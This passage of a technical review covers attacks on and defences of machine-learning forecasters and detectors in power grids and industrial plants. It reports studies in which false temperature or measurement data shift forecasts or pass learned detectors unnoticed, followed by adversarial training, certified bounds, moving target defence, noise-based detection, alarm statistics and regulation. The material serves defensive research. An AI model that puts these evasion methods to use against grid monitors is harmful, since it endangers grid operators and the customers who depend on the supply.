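Swiss load in the study was mostly between 6,500 and 9,500 MW, so the megawatt figures are comparable with those of the invented region. Temperature changes of no more than 1 °F moved some hourly forecasts by over 500 MW. In the invented region, load changes by 125 MW per degree, a figure based on PJM's customers, so the networks probably responded far more strongly to temperature than real customers do.

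The researchers then used the forecasts to schedule seven simulated generators with a total capacity of 11,900 MW and a reserve of 3 percent. At a load of 8,000 MW, that reserve is 240 MW, which covers the usual forecast error but not a forecast more than 1,000 MW too low. When false temperatures lowered the forecasts, the simulated operator had to disconnect customers on 19 to 22 of 70 days. On 60 to 63 days, the scheduled generators could not change their output fast enough to follow the load. Raising the forecasts did less harm because it only led the operator to start plants it didn't need. On some days this added four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000.

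Outages on a real grid could differ from these figures. The simulation used only the generators scheduled the day before, without the imports, fast-starting plants or revised forecasts that could help a real operator. But it also left out transmission line limits, and Chen and colleagues expected more damage with them included. They do not report how often the generators failed to follow the load with correct temperatures, so it is unclear how many of those 60 to 63 days were due to the false data.

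The attacker also had the advantage of an exact copy of the operator's training data, and the researchers acknowledge that a smaller or different set could weaken the attack. No detector examined the temperatures. The researchers instead relied on the 4 °F limit, assuming that changes of that size would go unnoticed.

A follow-up paper, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), added transmission limits on test grids with 14 and 118 nodes. It reports a high probability of load shedding on the smaller grid, and that false data in a few places affected the entire larger grid.

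Both studies used networks that are now old, and sensitivity has to be measured separately for each forecaster. A time-series foundation model, pretrained on many unrelated series, could be more or less sensitive than those networks. If it reads only past load, false temperatures cannot affect it, but false load readings can.

The 2019 Swiss study cites no real attack on a forecaster's weather data. However, bad data from an outside supplier have reached a control room by accident, as in the Australian event of August 2025.

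### Limiting how far a forecast can move

Chen and colleagues recommend checking the distribution of the inputs and using robust statistics, but they tested neither. A simple robust statistic is the median of forecasts from three weather suppliers. If two honest suppliers forecast 84 and 86 °F, the median stays between those values whatever the third sends, so a single false supplier can shift the temperature by at most 2 °F. This limit holds even if the attacker knows the rule, as long as the other two suppliers are honest. The protection is weaker if all three rely on the same public weather model, because false data in that model would reach every supplier.

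Even 2 °F is too much for the forecaster with weights of 225 and −100, which could still be wrong by 650 MW. Engineers can reduce that sensitivity by training the model on perturbed data, a method known as adversarial training. Instead of the error on each recorded input, training then minimises the largest error that any permitted change could cause. For a linear model and absolute errors, that largest error has an exact form:

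$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\,|y-f(x+\delta)| = |y-f(x)| + \epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

The extra term penalises weights with opposite signs. The penalty is smaller for weights of 62.5 and 62.5, whose absolute values add up to 125, than for 225 and −100, whose absolute values add up to 325. The largest effect of shifting each input by up to 4 °F therefore falls from 1,300 to 500 MW.

The forecaster's sensitivity to temperature cannot fall much further without making its forecasts worse. A real rise of 4 °F at both stations adds 500 MW of load, and the forecaster cannot distinguish a false rise of this kind from a real one. A model that ignored half of every rise would be less affected by false data, but its forecast would be 250 MW too low when the 4 °F rise was real. Better training removes the excess sensitivity, but only trustworthy weather data can prevent the remaining error.

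For a neural network, training can only approximate the largest error, so it guarantees nothing. A certified bound does. A program starts with the permitted range of each input and calculates how far the values in each layer can move. If value $i$ can deviate by $r_i$, and $W_{ji}$ is the weight from it to value $j$ in the next layer, then

$$r_j' \le \sum_i |W_{ji}|\,r_i$$

The usual nonlinear functions between a network's layers don't increase the deviations caused by manipulated inputs. The deviation calculated at the output is an upper limit, in megawatts, on how far any input within the permitted range can shift the forecast. This limit holds even if the attacker knows the whole network, because it covers every change within that range, not just those someone has tried.

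The method can overstate the effect of a manipulated input because it adds up worst cases that may be unable to occur together. If two values inside the network each shift the forecast by 300 MW but always in opposite directions, the true effect is zero, yet the method gives a bound of 600 MW. This excess can grow over several layers until the bound is useless. For example, a guarantee that the forecast for an 8,000 MW region cannot move by more than 3,000 MW would not help anyone plan reserves. A tight bound would be useful for planning reserves, and an engineer could also use it to choose between two equally accurate forecasters.

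### The room a learned boundary leaves

A learned detector may instead respond too little, because the range it accepts as normal is wide enough to include harmful data. Haider, Mali and colleagues (2026), in *Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids*, calculated how much harm data within such a range can do. Their simulated grids have a control system that uses synchronised measurements from distant places to damp slow oscillations between regions. The detectors limit how much each signal may change from one report to the next.

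The researchers compared a fixed limit with limits from four learned detectors, each set to flag 2 percent of normal data. They assumed an attacker who knew the detector exactly, and used an optimisation program to find the most harmful false data that would raise no alarm. The score in the table sums the frequency and voltage deviations over 20 seconds. Without an attack, it was 242 on the 39-node grid and 290 on the 118-node grid.

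| Grid and detector | Permitted change in frequency per report | Score under attack | Time at which frequency reached 60.5 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 nodes, fixed limit | 0.70% | 788 | 6.7 s |
| 39 nodes, three learned detectors | 0.38% | 509 | 14.7 s |
| 39 nodes, LSTM | 1.03% | 665 | 16.7 s |
| 118 nodes, fixed limit | 0.70% | 2,352 | 9.7 s |
| 118 nodes, two learned detectors | 0.27% | 1,059 | 16.7–17.0 s |
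| 118 nodes, LSTM | 0.38% | 1,141 | 14.8 s |

On the smaller grid, three quite different detectors had learned the same limit, so the worst attack against each was identical. The LSTM, which predicts the next reading, had learned a frequency limit even wider than the fixed one, and its score was 31 percent higher than the other three detectors' score. Haider and colleagues conclude that the width of the limit matters more than the type of detector, and that operators should compare a learned limit with the fixed limit it replaces. This comparison takes little effort and would have exposed the LSTM's weakness before any attack.

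The conclusion holds for the total deviation but not for how quickly the frequency rises. Protective relays start to disconnect generators at 60.5 Hz, and on the smaller grid the frequency took two seconds longer to reach that level with the LSTM's wide limit than with the narrower ones. The abstract claims that the learned limits prevent these disconnections, but the tables and concluding section show only a delay of about 5 to 10 seconds. That is too short for a person to respond but might be long enough for an automatic fallback.

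The test also favored the detectors because the researchers set the limits from a simulation of the same disturbance during which the attack took place. An operator would have to set them from other disturbances, which could raise the false-alarm rate well above 2 percent. The limits widen during a disturbance, so false data can deviate further without triggering an alarm when the grid is under stress.

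All the learned detectors let voltage deviate by 12 to 14 percent, beyond the permitted 10 percent, because they limit the change per report but not the sum of the changes. The tank's rate check has the same gap. Haider and colleagues propose adding a monitor that raises an alarm when cumulative displacement becomes too large, but they have not tested it. Its limit may be hard to set because frequency and voltage also stay away from normal after a real power plant failure. False readings could also hide the drift from a monitor that has no trusted signal.

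The study also suggests where to spend money on protection. Falsifying only the generation-control readings took more than 13 seconds to shift the frequency by 0.5 Hz, while falsifying the voltage-control and wide-area signals as well took about 6 seconds. But the wide-area system reduces oscillations by only about 10 percent in normal operation, so an operator who ranked signals by everyday usefulness would probably protect its signals last.

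### Classifiers that learned from examples of false data

Some detectors learn to distinguish normal grid measurements from false data that passes the residual test in state estimation. A small change in input can change the output of these detectors, as it can with forecasters. Altering the false data further can make a detector label it as normal while the residual test still raises no alarm.

Published results for adversarial training, the obvious remedy here too, differ widely. Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, report that an undefended network detected 30 to 40 percent of such altered data on four test grids, and that adversarial training raised this to between 59 and 64 percent. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, tested two versions of adversarial training and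 two other fixed defences against an attacker who kept up with the defended model's current parameters. None of the four detected any of the altered data on any of three grids. All four still classified between 89 and 99 percent of normal measurements and ordinary false data correctly, so a detection rate measured on ordinary false data does not indicate how well a defence detects altered data.

These results come from classifiers, where a small shift can reverse the answer. A forecaster outputs a number, so adversarial training can be worthwhile even if it reduces the error without eliminating it.

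Riya and colleagues' own defence appends random values to the classifier's inputs, drawn from the usual range of the less important measurements. It detected 92 to 96 percent of the altered data. Appending zeros instead detected 93 to 95 percent, so the randomness brought no clear benefit in this test. The randomness is meant to resist an attacker who knows about the added inputs, but the simulated attacker did not know about them, and Riya and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. Three entries in the paper's reference list have placeholders such as "Author, A." instead of names, which is a reason to wait for independent confirmation of the results.

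### Changing the models and the grid

Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor instead apply moving target defence to the classifier. They make ten variants by randomly changing its parameters and retraining each on different data, then combine their outputs by vote. False data that mislead the original classifier may mislead some variants but usually not most of them. Operators replace the whole set at intervals.

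The grid itself can change as well. Devices on some transmission lines can alter their reactance, which affects how power divides among the lines. The measurements then follow a slightly different model, and false data designed for the old one no longer fit. The researchers express the size of this change as an angle between the old and new models, where zero means no change. On a 14-node grid with such devices on seven lines, they obtained these results:

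| Defence | Change to the grid (angle) | Altered data detected | Time to prepare | Extra generating cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten classifiers, six with adversarial training | None | 94.2% | 64 min | None |
| Residual test only | 0.40 | Over 99% | None | 1.6% |
| One retrained classifier | 0.40 | Over 99% | 19 s | 1.6% |
| Ten classifiers, none with adversarial training | 0.35 | Over 99% | 18 min | 0.96% |
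| Ten classifiers, one with adversarial training | 0.15 | Over 99% | 26 min | 0.1% |

The combination in the last row is the most attractive, because neither part would work as well alone. With an angle of only 0.15, the residual test alone detected 9 percent. The preparation time should not matter much, since operators can build the next set of classifiers while the current one is running. But the costs exclude the purchase of the line devices, and every result comes from simulation.

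The attacker in these tests knew the original classifier and grid settings, but not the current ones. The fixed defences that scored zero faced an attacker with current knowledge, so comparing zero with 99 percent overstates the advantage. An attacker who knows all ten classifiers and the voting rule can treat them as one larger fixed classifier, and the study does not report how often it would detect false data designed against it. The defence depends on operators making changes faster than an attacker can learn about them. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that changing the lines every few hours is enough.

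### Data with too little noise

Another detection method looks for the lack of noise in some computer-generated measurements. An attacker who has old records but no model of the grid can train a neural network to produce a complete set of plausible readings. Real meters have random errors, which the network cannot predict from its input. If training minimises squared error, the network's best output is the average reading for that input, so most of the noise disappears.

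*Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) shows that the missing noise is hard to find in the raw readings because normal changes in load are much larger. State estimation removes those changes and leaves mainly the meter errors, so for real data the sum of squared residuals $J$ should be close to its degrees of freedom. On a 14-node grid with 41 degrees of freedom, the median of $J$ was 40.2 for real data and between 1.9 and 10 for fake data from three kinds of generator.

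The usual chi-squared test raises an alarm only when $J$ is too large, so it caught 1 to 5 percent of the generated data. Liu and colleagues added a lower threshold, so that the test also raises an alarm when $J$ is smaller than normal measurement noise would produce. The two-sided test caught 89 to 93 percent on the 14-node grid and 99 percent on a 118-node grid. It needs no examples of false data and takes less than a millionth of a second after state estimation.

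Standard learned detectors, including an autoencoder, caught at most 6 percent of the generated data when using the same residuals. They flag readings far from the normal average, so they score residuals close to zero as exceptionally normal.

The false-alarm rate was about 4 percent, which would mean 12 false alarms a day if the control centre ran state estimation every five minutes. On a large grid, the lower threshold could be set further below the mean. With 356 degrees of freedom, as in the 118-node case, $J$ normally has a mean of 356 and a standard deviation of 27, while the generated data had medians between 8 and 16. Setting the lower threshold at 200 would put it almost six standard deviations below the mean and still catch at least half of the generated data of each kind. This calculation assumes that the noise is normally distributed and independent. When Liu and colleagues used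 other distributions or correlated noise, the detection rate of their two-sided test fell from nearly 100 percent to between 70 and 88 percent.

They also checked whether an attacker could imitate noise by stopping a generator's training early, while its errors were still large. On the 14-node grid, this did not work reliably. Whenever the usual test caught no more than 6 percent of the data, the two-sided test caught at least 73 percent. They explicitly exclude attackers who adapt to the new test, so the published detection rates do not apply to someone who knows about it and tries to restore the missing noise.

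## False alarms, operators and official requirements

### How many alarms are right

A test that runs every second runs 86,400 times a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent gives 864 false alarms a day. How seriously an operator should take any one alarm also depends on the base rate, the share of test windows that contain a fault. If the base rate is $\pi$, the monitor flags a share $d$ of faulty windows, and its false-alarm rate is $f$, then

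$$\Pr(\text{fault}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose one window in 10,000 contains a fault, and the monitor catches 95 percent of faults and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal windows. Out of a million windows, 100 contain a fault, and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 normal windows, so about 0.9 percent of its alarms are correct. Catching every fault would raise this share to 1.0 percent. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 normal windows.

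AEMO's rate check on Australian dispatch prices did about as badly in 2021, when 0.8 percent of its alarms were right.

### What it costs to have fewer alarms

Running the same test less often reduces the number of alarms. With a 1 percent false alarm rate, one test a minute gives 14 false alarms a day, and one test an hour gives one every four days. But the share of alarms that are correct stays at 0.9 percent if the detection rate and base rate don't change. That share improves only if the monitor uses the extra readings in a longer window, for example by averaging them.

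Suppose a fault shifts one of the tank's residuals by two standard deviations, and the gauge gives one reading a minute with independent errors. The table compares a limit on single readings with a limit on the average of ten readings, again assuming one faulty window in 10,000.

| | Single readings, limit of 3 standard deviations | Average of ten, limit of 4 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 4 a day | One every 110 days |
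| Faulty windows flagged | 16% | 99% |
| Alarms that are right | 0.6% | 61% |
| Average delay | 6 minutes | 11 minutes |

The average is far more reliable but takes about five minutes longer. With a surplus of 180 cubic metres an hour, the tank level rises another 15 cm in that time. If successive errors are correlated, averaging cancels less of the noise, so reliability improves less.

The next table adds a second test to the one-second test with 864 false alarms a day. Both tests have the same error rates, and the monitor raises an alarm only if both flag the same window.

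| Rule | False alarms a day | Faulty windows flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 864 | 95% | 0.9% |
| Second test with unrelated errors | 9 | 90% | 47% |
| Second test that repeats one in five of the first test's false alarms | 173 | 90% | 4% |

Running two tests side by side adds no delay, but they share many false alarms if they read the same gauge. Requiring three alarms in a row from one test adds only two seconds, but it is also less effective when false alarms cluster. It leaves one false alarm every 12 days if they are independent, but 108 a day if half of them are immediately followed by another.

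Engineers can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. For the load forecaster, the monitor could log errors above 200 MW, message a forecasting engineer above 300 MW, and sound an alarm in the control room above 400 MW. In normal operation, the engineer would get about 24 false messages a year, and the control room would get about one false alarm every two years. If a fault added a constant 200 MW to the errors, the engineer would get a message after about six hours on average, and the control-room alarm would sound after 44.

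A cheap response can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false, as long as the probability of a real fault times the loss the response would prevent exceeds the cost of responding. If an unnecessary switch to the pump's fallback costs \$200 and an overflow costs \$20,000, switching makes sense when an alarm has more than a 1 percent chance of being right. The calculation is different for alarms that need a person, because a person can investigate only so many.

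### How many alarms an operator can handle

ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and IEC 62682, the international standard based on it, treat about one alarm every ten minutes per operator, or roughly 150 a day, as very likely acceptable. They set the most an operator can manage at about 300 a day. EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of equipment users, has a similar scale and classes one alarm every two minutes as probably too demanding.

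The one-second test, with a false alarm every 100 seconds, exceeds all of these limits by itself. Run once a minute instead, it would produce about a tenth of the acceptable number of alarms. Ten such monitors would leave a plant no room for its ordinary alarms about pumps, pressures and tanks.

Daily averages can hide bursts, so the standards also count ten-minute periods with more than ten alarms. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before an explosion in 1994, according to the UK Health and Safety Executive's investigation (1997). The benchmarks for average rates are less well supported because they come mainly from industry experience, and ISA-18.2 treats them as approximate.

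A single fault can cause a burst of alarms because several monitors respond to it. If the weather feed switches units, the range check, the detector of unfamiliar inputs and the comparison with a second forecast may all raise alarms within minutes. A single test can also raise the same alarm repeatedly. With the settings used earlier, a CUSUM that resets after each alarm would report a stuck gauge about every ten minutes. Control-room software should combine alarms from the same fault into one standing alarm. Poorly designed monitors would add to data overload and operators' growing mental workload, which CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, listed in a 2024 brochure among the problems that machine learning might relieve.

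People also adjust their responses to how often alarms are right. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90 percent of participants in a laboratory test responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true. An operator who did this with the one-second monitor would respond to about one alarm in 100 and usually ignore a real fault. The least reliable alarms in the test were right a quarter of the time, so this extrapolates well beyond the experiment. But AEMO's staff, whose alarms were almost always false, did mistakenly clear most of the real cases in 2021.

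### What an alarm about a model should tell its reader

ISA-18.2 reserves the word "alarm" for conditions that need a timely response from the operator. A slow decline in forecast accuracy therefore belongs in a report to the engineers, even if the decline is certain. For each real alarm, engineers should write down the likely cause, the consequence of doing nothing, the correct response and the time available.

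A message such as "anomaly score 0.97" does not identify the fault, its possible consequence, the time left to act or the available actions. If a tank's level gauge has been stuck at 3 m for ten minutes while the level rises 3 cm a minute, a useful alarm would read: "Level gauge shows 3.0 m, but the flow meters imply 3.3 m. Possible overflow in 23 minutes. Check the site camera, or switch to the fallback within 13 minutes." The 13-minute deadline allows for the ten minutes that the fallback needs.

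For the load forecaster, the operator needs to know the size and direction of the error, when it began, and which inputs are suspect. A message such as "Forecast about 100 MW too low since 2 p.m. yesterday, when the weather feed changed" lets the operator schedule more generation at once. The message is more useful if it also shows how often this kind of alarm has been right and whether the system has already switched to a fallback or a second forecast.

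The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies makes similar recommendations. In a fictional example about a generator, the agencies require that false alarms be rare and that alarms give context and enable operators to act. They suggest showing a model's performance on the screens operators already use, and training staff to check its output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses. They also encourage operators to try tools that explain a model's decisions, but say it is unclear whether such tools are good enough for industrial control.

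### Reliance on the model and running by hand

CISA and its partners warn that operators may miss safety-related information because the AI missed it, and may lose the skills to run equipment manually. Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice, but leaves them to handle the unusual situations it can't.

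Asking a person to approve every action is only a partial solution. A controller that acts every five minutes, as Google's did, would need 288 approvals a day. That is close to the most alarms an operator can manage, and because nearly all of the actions would be fine, the operator could easily start approving them out of habit. For AI that directly changes control logic, CISA and its partners suggest involving people more selectively, using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person must step in.

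Some organisations do not know whether their AI can change anything in the control system. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) describes a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company. It covered operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that run physical equipment. Thirty-seven percent of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, optimisation or process control. Among AI systems in operation, 26 percent could write data or commands back to the control system, and respondents were unsure about another 26 percent. The survey report recommends rejecting set-points outside equipment limits, limiting how fast they change, flagging unusual values, and having a person approve safety-related changes.

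If the learned component and its fallback both fail, people have to run the process by hand. Another SANS survey, the 2026 *State of ICS/OT Security*, suggests that few organisations are sure they could do this for long. According to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026), SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could sustain safe production for more than 48 hours without centralised control systems. Of these, 15 percent said yes, 34 percent said they were partially capable and 40 percent did not know.

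The question was about losing the whole control system after a cyberattack. A plant that loses only a learned controller keeps its screens, alarms and conventional control loops, so more than 15 percent could probably cope with that loss. Help Net Security describes the respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, but Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) describes them as IT and security professionals. If the second description is more accurate, many of the "don't know" answers may come from people who do not run the plant.

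The survey is stronger evidence that few organisations have tested manual operation, since only 29 percent test their resilience plans at least once a year. In a smaller sample, security leaders required IT security staff to take part in 83 percent of their planning exercises, but plant managers and frontline operators in only 58 percent. In 2023, 56 percent of respondents to a SANS Institute survey had documented and exercised a plan for reduced or manual operation. Having a plan is different from being able to follow it for two days, so this figure doesn't show a decline. Operators at the ENEOS distillation column used to adjust two valves every 15 minutes. Running it by hand for 48 hours would take about 190 rounds of adjustments, by staff who may not have done the job for years.

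### Which official texts are binding

Several official texts apply to a monitored model, but few are both binding and specific.

| Text | Binding? | Relevant test or number |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 guidance from CISA and partners | No | No false-alarm rate, and one statistical method in an example |
| ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191 | Only where a law, permit or contract refers to them | Alarms per operator |
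| EU AI Act | Yes, with the duties for infrastructure starting in December 2027 | Time limits for logs and incident reports, but no statistical test |
| NERC reliability standards | Yes, for the North American high-voltage grid | None specific to learned components |
| IEC 61508, on functional safety | Only where a law, permit or contract refers to it | Probability that a safety function fails |

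### The December 2025 guidance

The guidance covers most of the methods in the earlier sections in general terms. CISA and its partners ask infrastructure operators to list their AI components and whatever depends on them, log the inputs and outputs, and set safe operating bounds that reveal drift. The log should identify the AI separately from people and other machines so that investigators can tell which one issued a command. They also ask operators to set thresholds for returning to a non-AI system and to plan, in their safety and incident procedures, how to bypass or replace the AI.

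Operators should know the monitor's false-positive and false-negative rates, and how the false-positive rate compares with the base rate of real faults. For a new component, the base rate is the hardest of these to find. If a load forecaster has run for three years, or 26,280 hours, without a known fault, its hourly fault rate could still be as high as about 1 in 8,800 at 95 percent confidence. Even at that rate, if a monitor caught 95 percent of faulty hours and had a 0.27 percent false-alarm rate, fewer than 4 percent of its alarms would be correct.

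The agencies don't set an acceptable false-alarm rate, detection delay or threshold. Their example of a predictive-maintenance system uses statistical process control, the family of methods that includes CUSUM, to detect outliers in predicted downtime, but they don't specify which chart or limits to use. The lack of detail is understandable in a document that covers everything from dams to traffic signals, but an operator could follow all of the guidance and still have a useless monitor.

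### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, or in critical digital infrastructure. A recital in the 2024 text describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. It gives water pressure monitoring as an example.

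A learned monitor could be high-risk under the Act even if the model it monitors is not. The load forecaster probably isn't high-risk, but a neural network that monitors a tank for overflow probably is. The pump controller is a borderline case. Its failure could endanger property, which fits the Act's general definition of a safety component, but the station needs some controller to function. A mass balance written by an engineer would normally fall outside the Act, because the Act does not treat rules defined only by people as AI.

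Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logging, state the system's accuracy, and design it to withstand errors and manipulated inputs, for example with backup or fail-safe plans. They must also enable people to oversee the system, override it, and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much. Companies that use a system must monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. Providers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, or within two days if it causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act does not set a minimum accuracy or a maximum false-alarm rate.

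These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for safety components of infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as pressure equipment. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. An operator who expects to retrain a controller therefore needs to know whether retraining counts as such a change.

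### North American grid rules

NERC's reliability standards are binding, but most apply in the same way whether or not a tool uses machine learning. TOP-010, for example, requires grid operators to have procedures for the quality of their real-time data and a separate monitor that tells staff when the alarm software has failed. The August 2003 blackout showed the need for such a monitor. An Ohio utility's alarm software stopped without warning, and its operators worked for more than an hour without knowing it. A monitor for a learned component can also stop unnoticed, so it should send a regular signal that it is still running.

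NERC has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, which the American Public Power Association has summarised, but white papers create no obligations. The mandatory standards that the US energy regulator FERC ordered in July 2026 will cover data centres and other computing facilities as users of electricity, not AI tools in control rooms (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*).

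Existing rules may also fail to cover changes to a model. NERC's standard CIP-010 requires utilities to keep a baseline record of the software on important grid computers and to authorise changes to it. *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a vendor's update can change how an AI tool behaves without affecting that baseline. The consultancy has an interest in pointing out such gaps, but this one is plausible, especially for a model that runs on the vendor's computers. A utility could detect most such updates by running the same 100 stored inputs through its forecaster every day and comparing the outputs with the previous day's.

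More specific advice may come from SAFERai.power, an initiative of EPRI, a research institute that works with electric utilities. According to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*, the initiative will produce a list of ways AI can fail, templates for documenting risks, and an open-source toolkit for assessing AI before deployment. NERC and PJM are among the founding members. Engineers would still need to monitor the AI after deployment, but the assessment could give them the list of faults to detect.

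### Functional-safety standards

Functional-safety standards set numerical limits, which the other texts lack. IEC 61508, the general standard, sorts safety functions that rarely have to act into four integrity levels by the probability that they fail when needed. Level 1 allows a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and level 2 between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If staff test the tank's inlet valve once a year, the chance that it is seized is 5 percent, which is in the level 1 range. With monthly tests the chance is 0.4 percent, which is in the level 2 range. However, the whole chain of sensor, logic and valve has to meet the limit, and the standard also requires a controlled design process.

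The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults in software at safety integrity level 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses how AI can be part of a safety-related system, including designs in which conventional software supervises the learned component. It is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. CISA and its partners note that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires, and strongly advise against letting large language models make safety decisions.

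For now, the simplest way to satisfy these standards is to keep the learned component out of the safety function and use a float switch and a tested valve to prevent the overflow. If a learned monitor had to prevent it instead, engineers would need evidence that the monitor rarely misses a fault. To show with 95 percent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, they would have to test it on about 300 realistic, independent faults without a miss.
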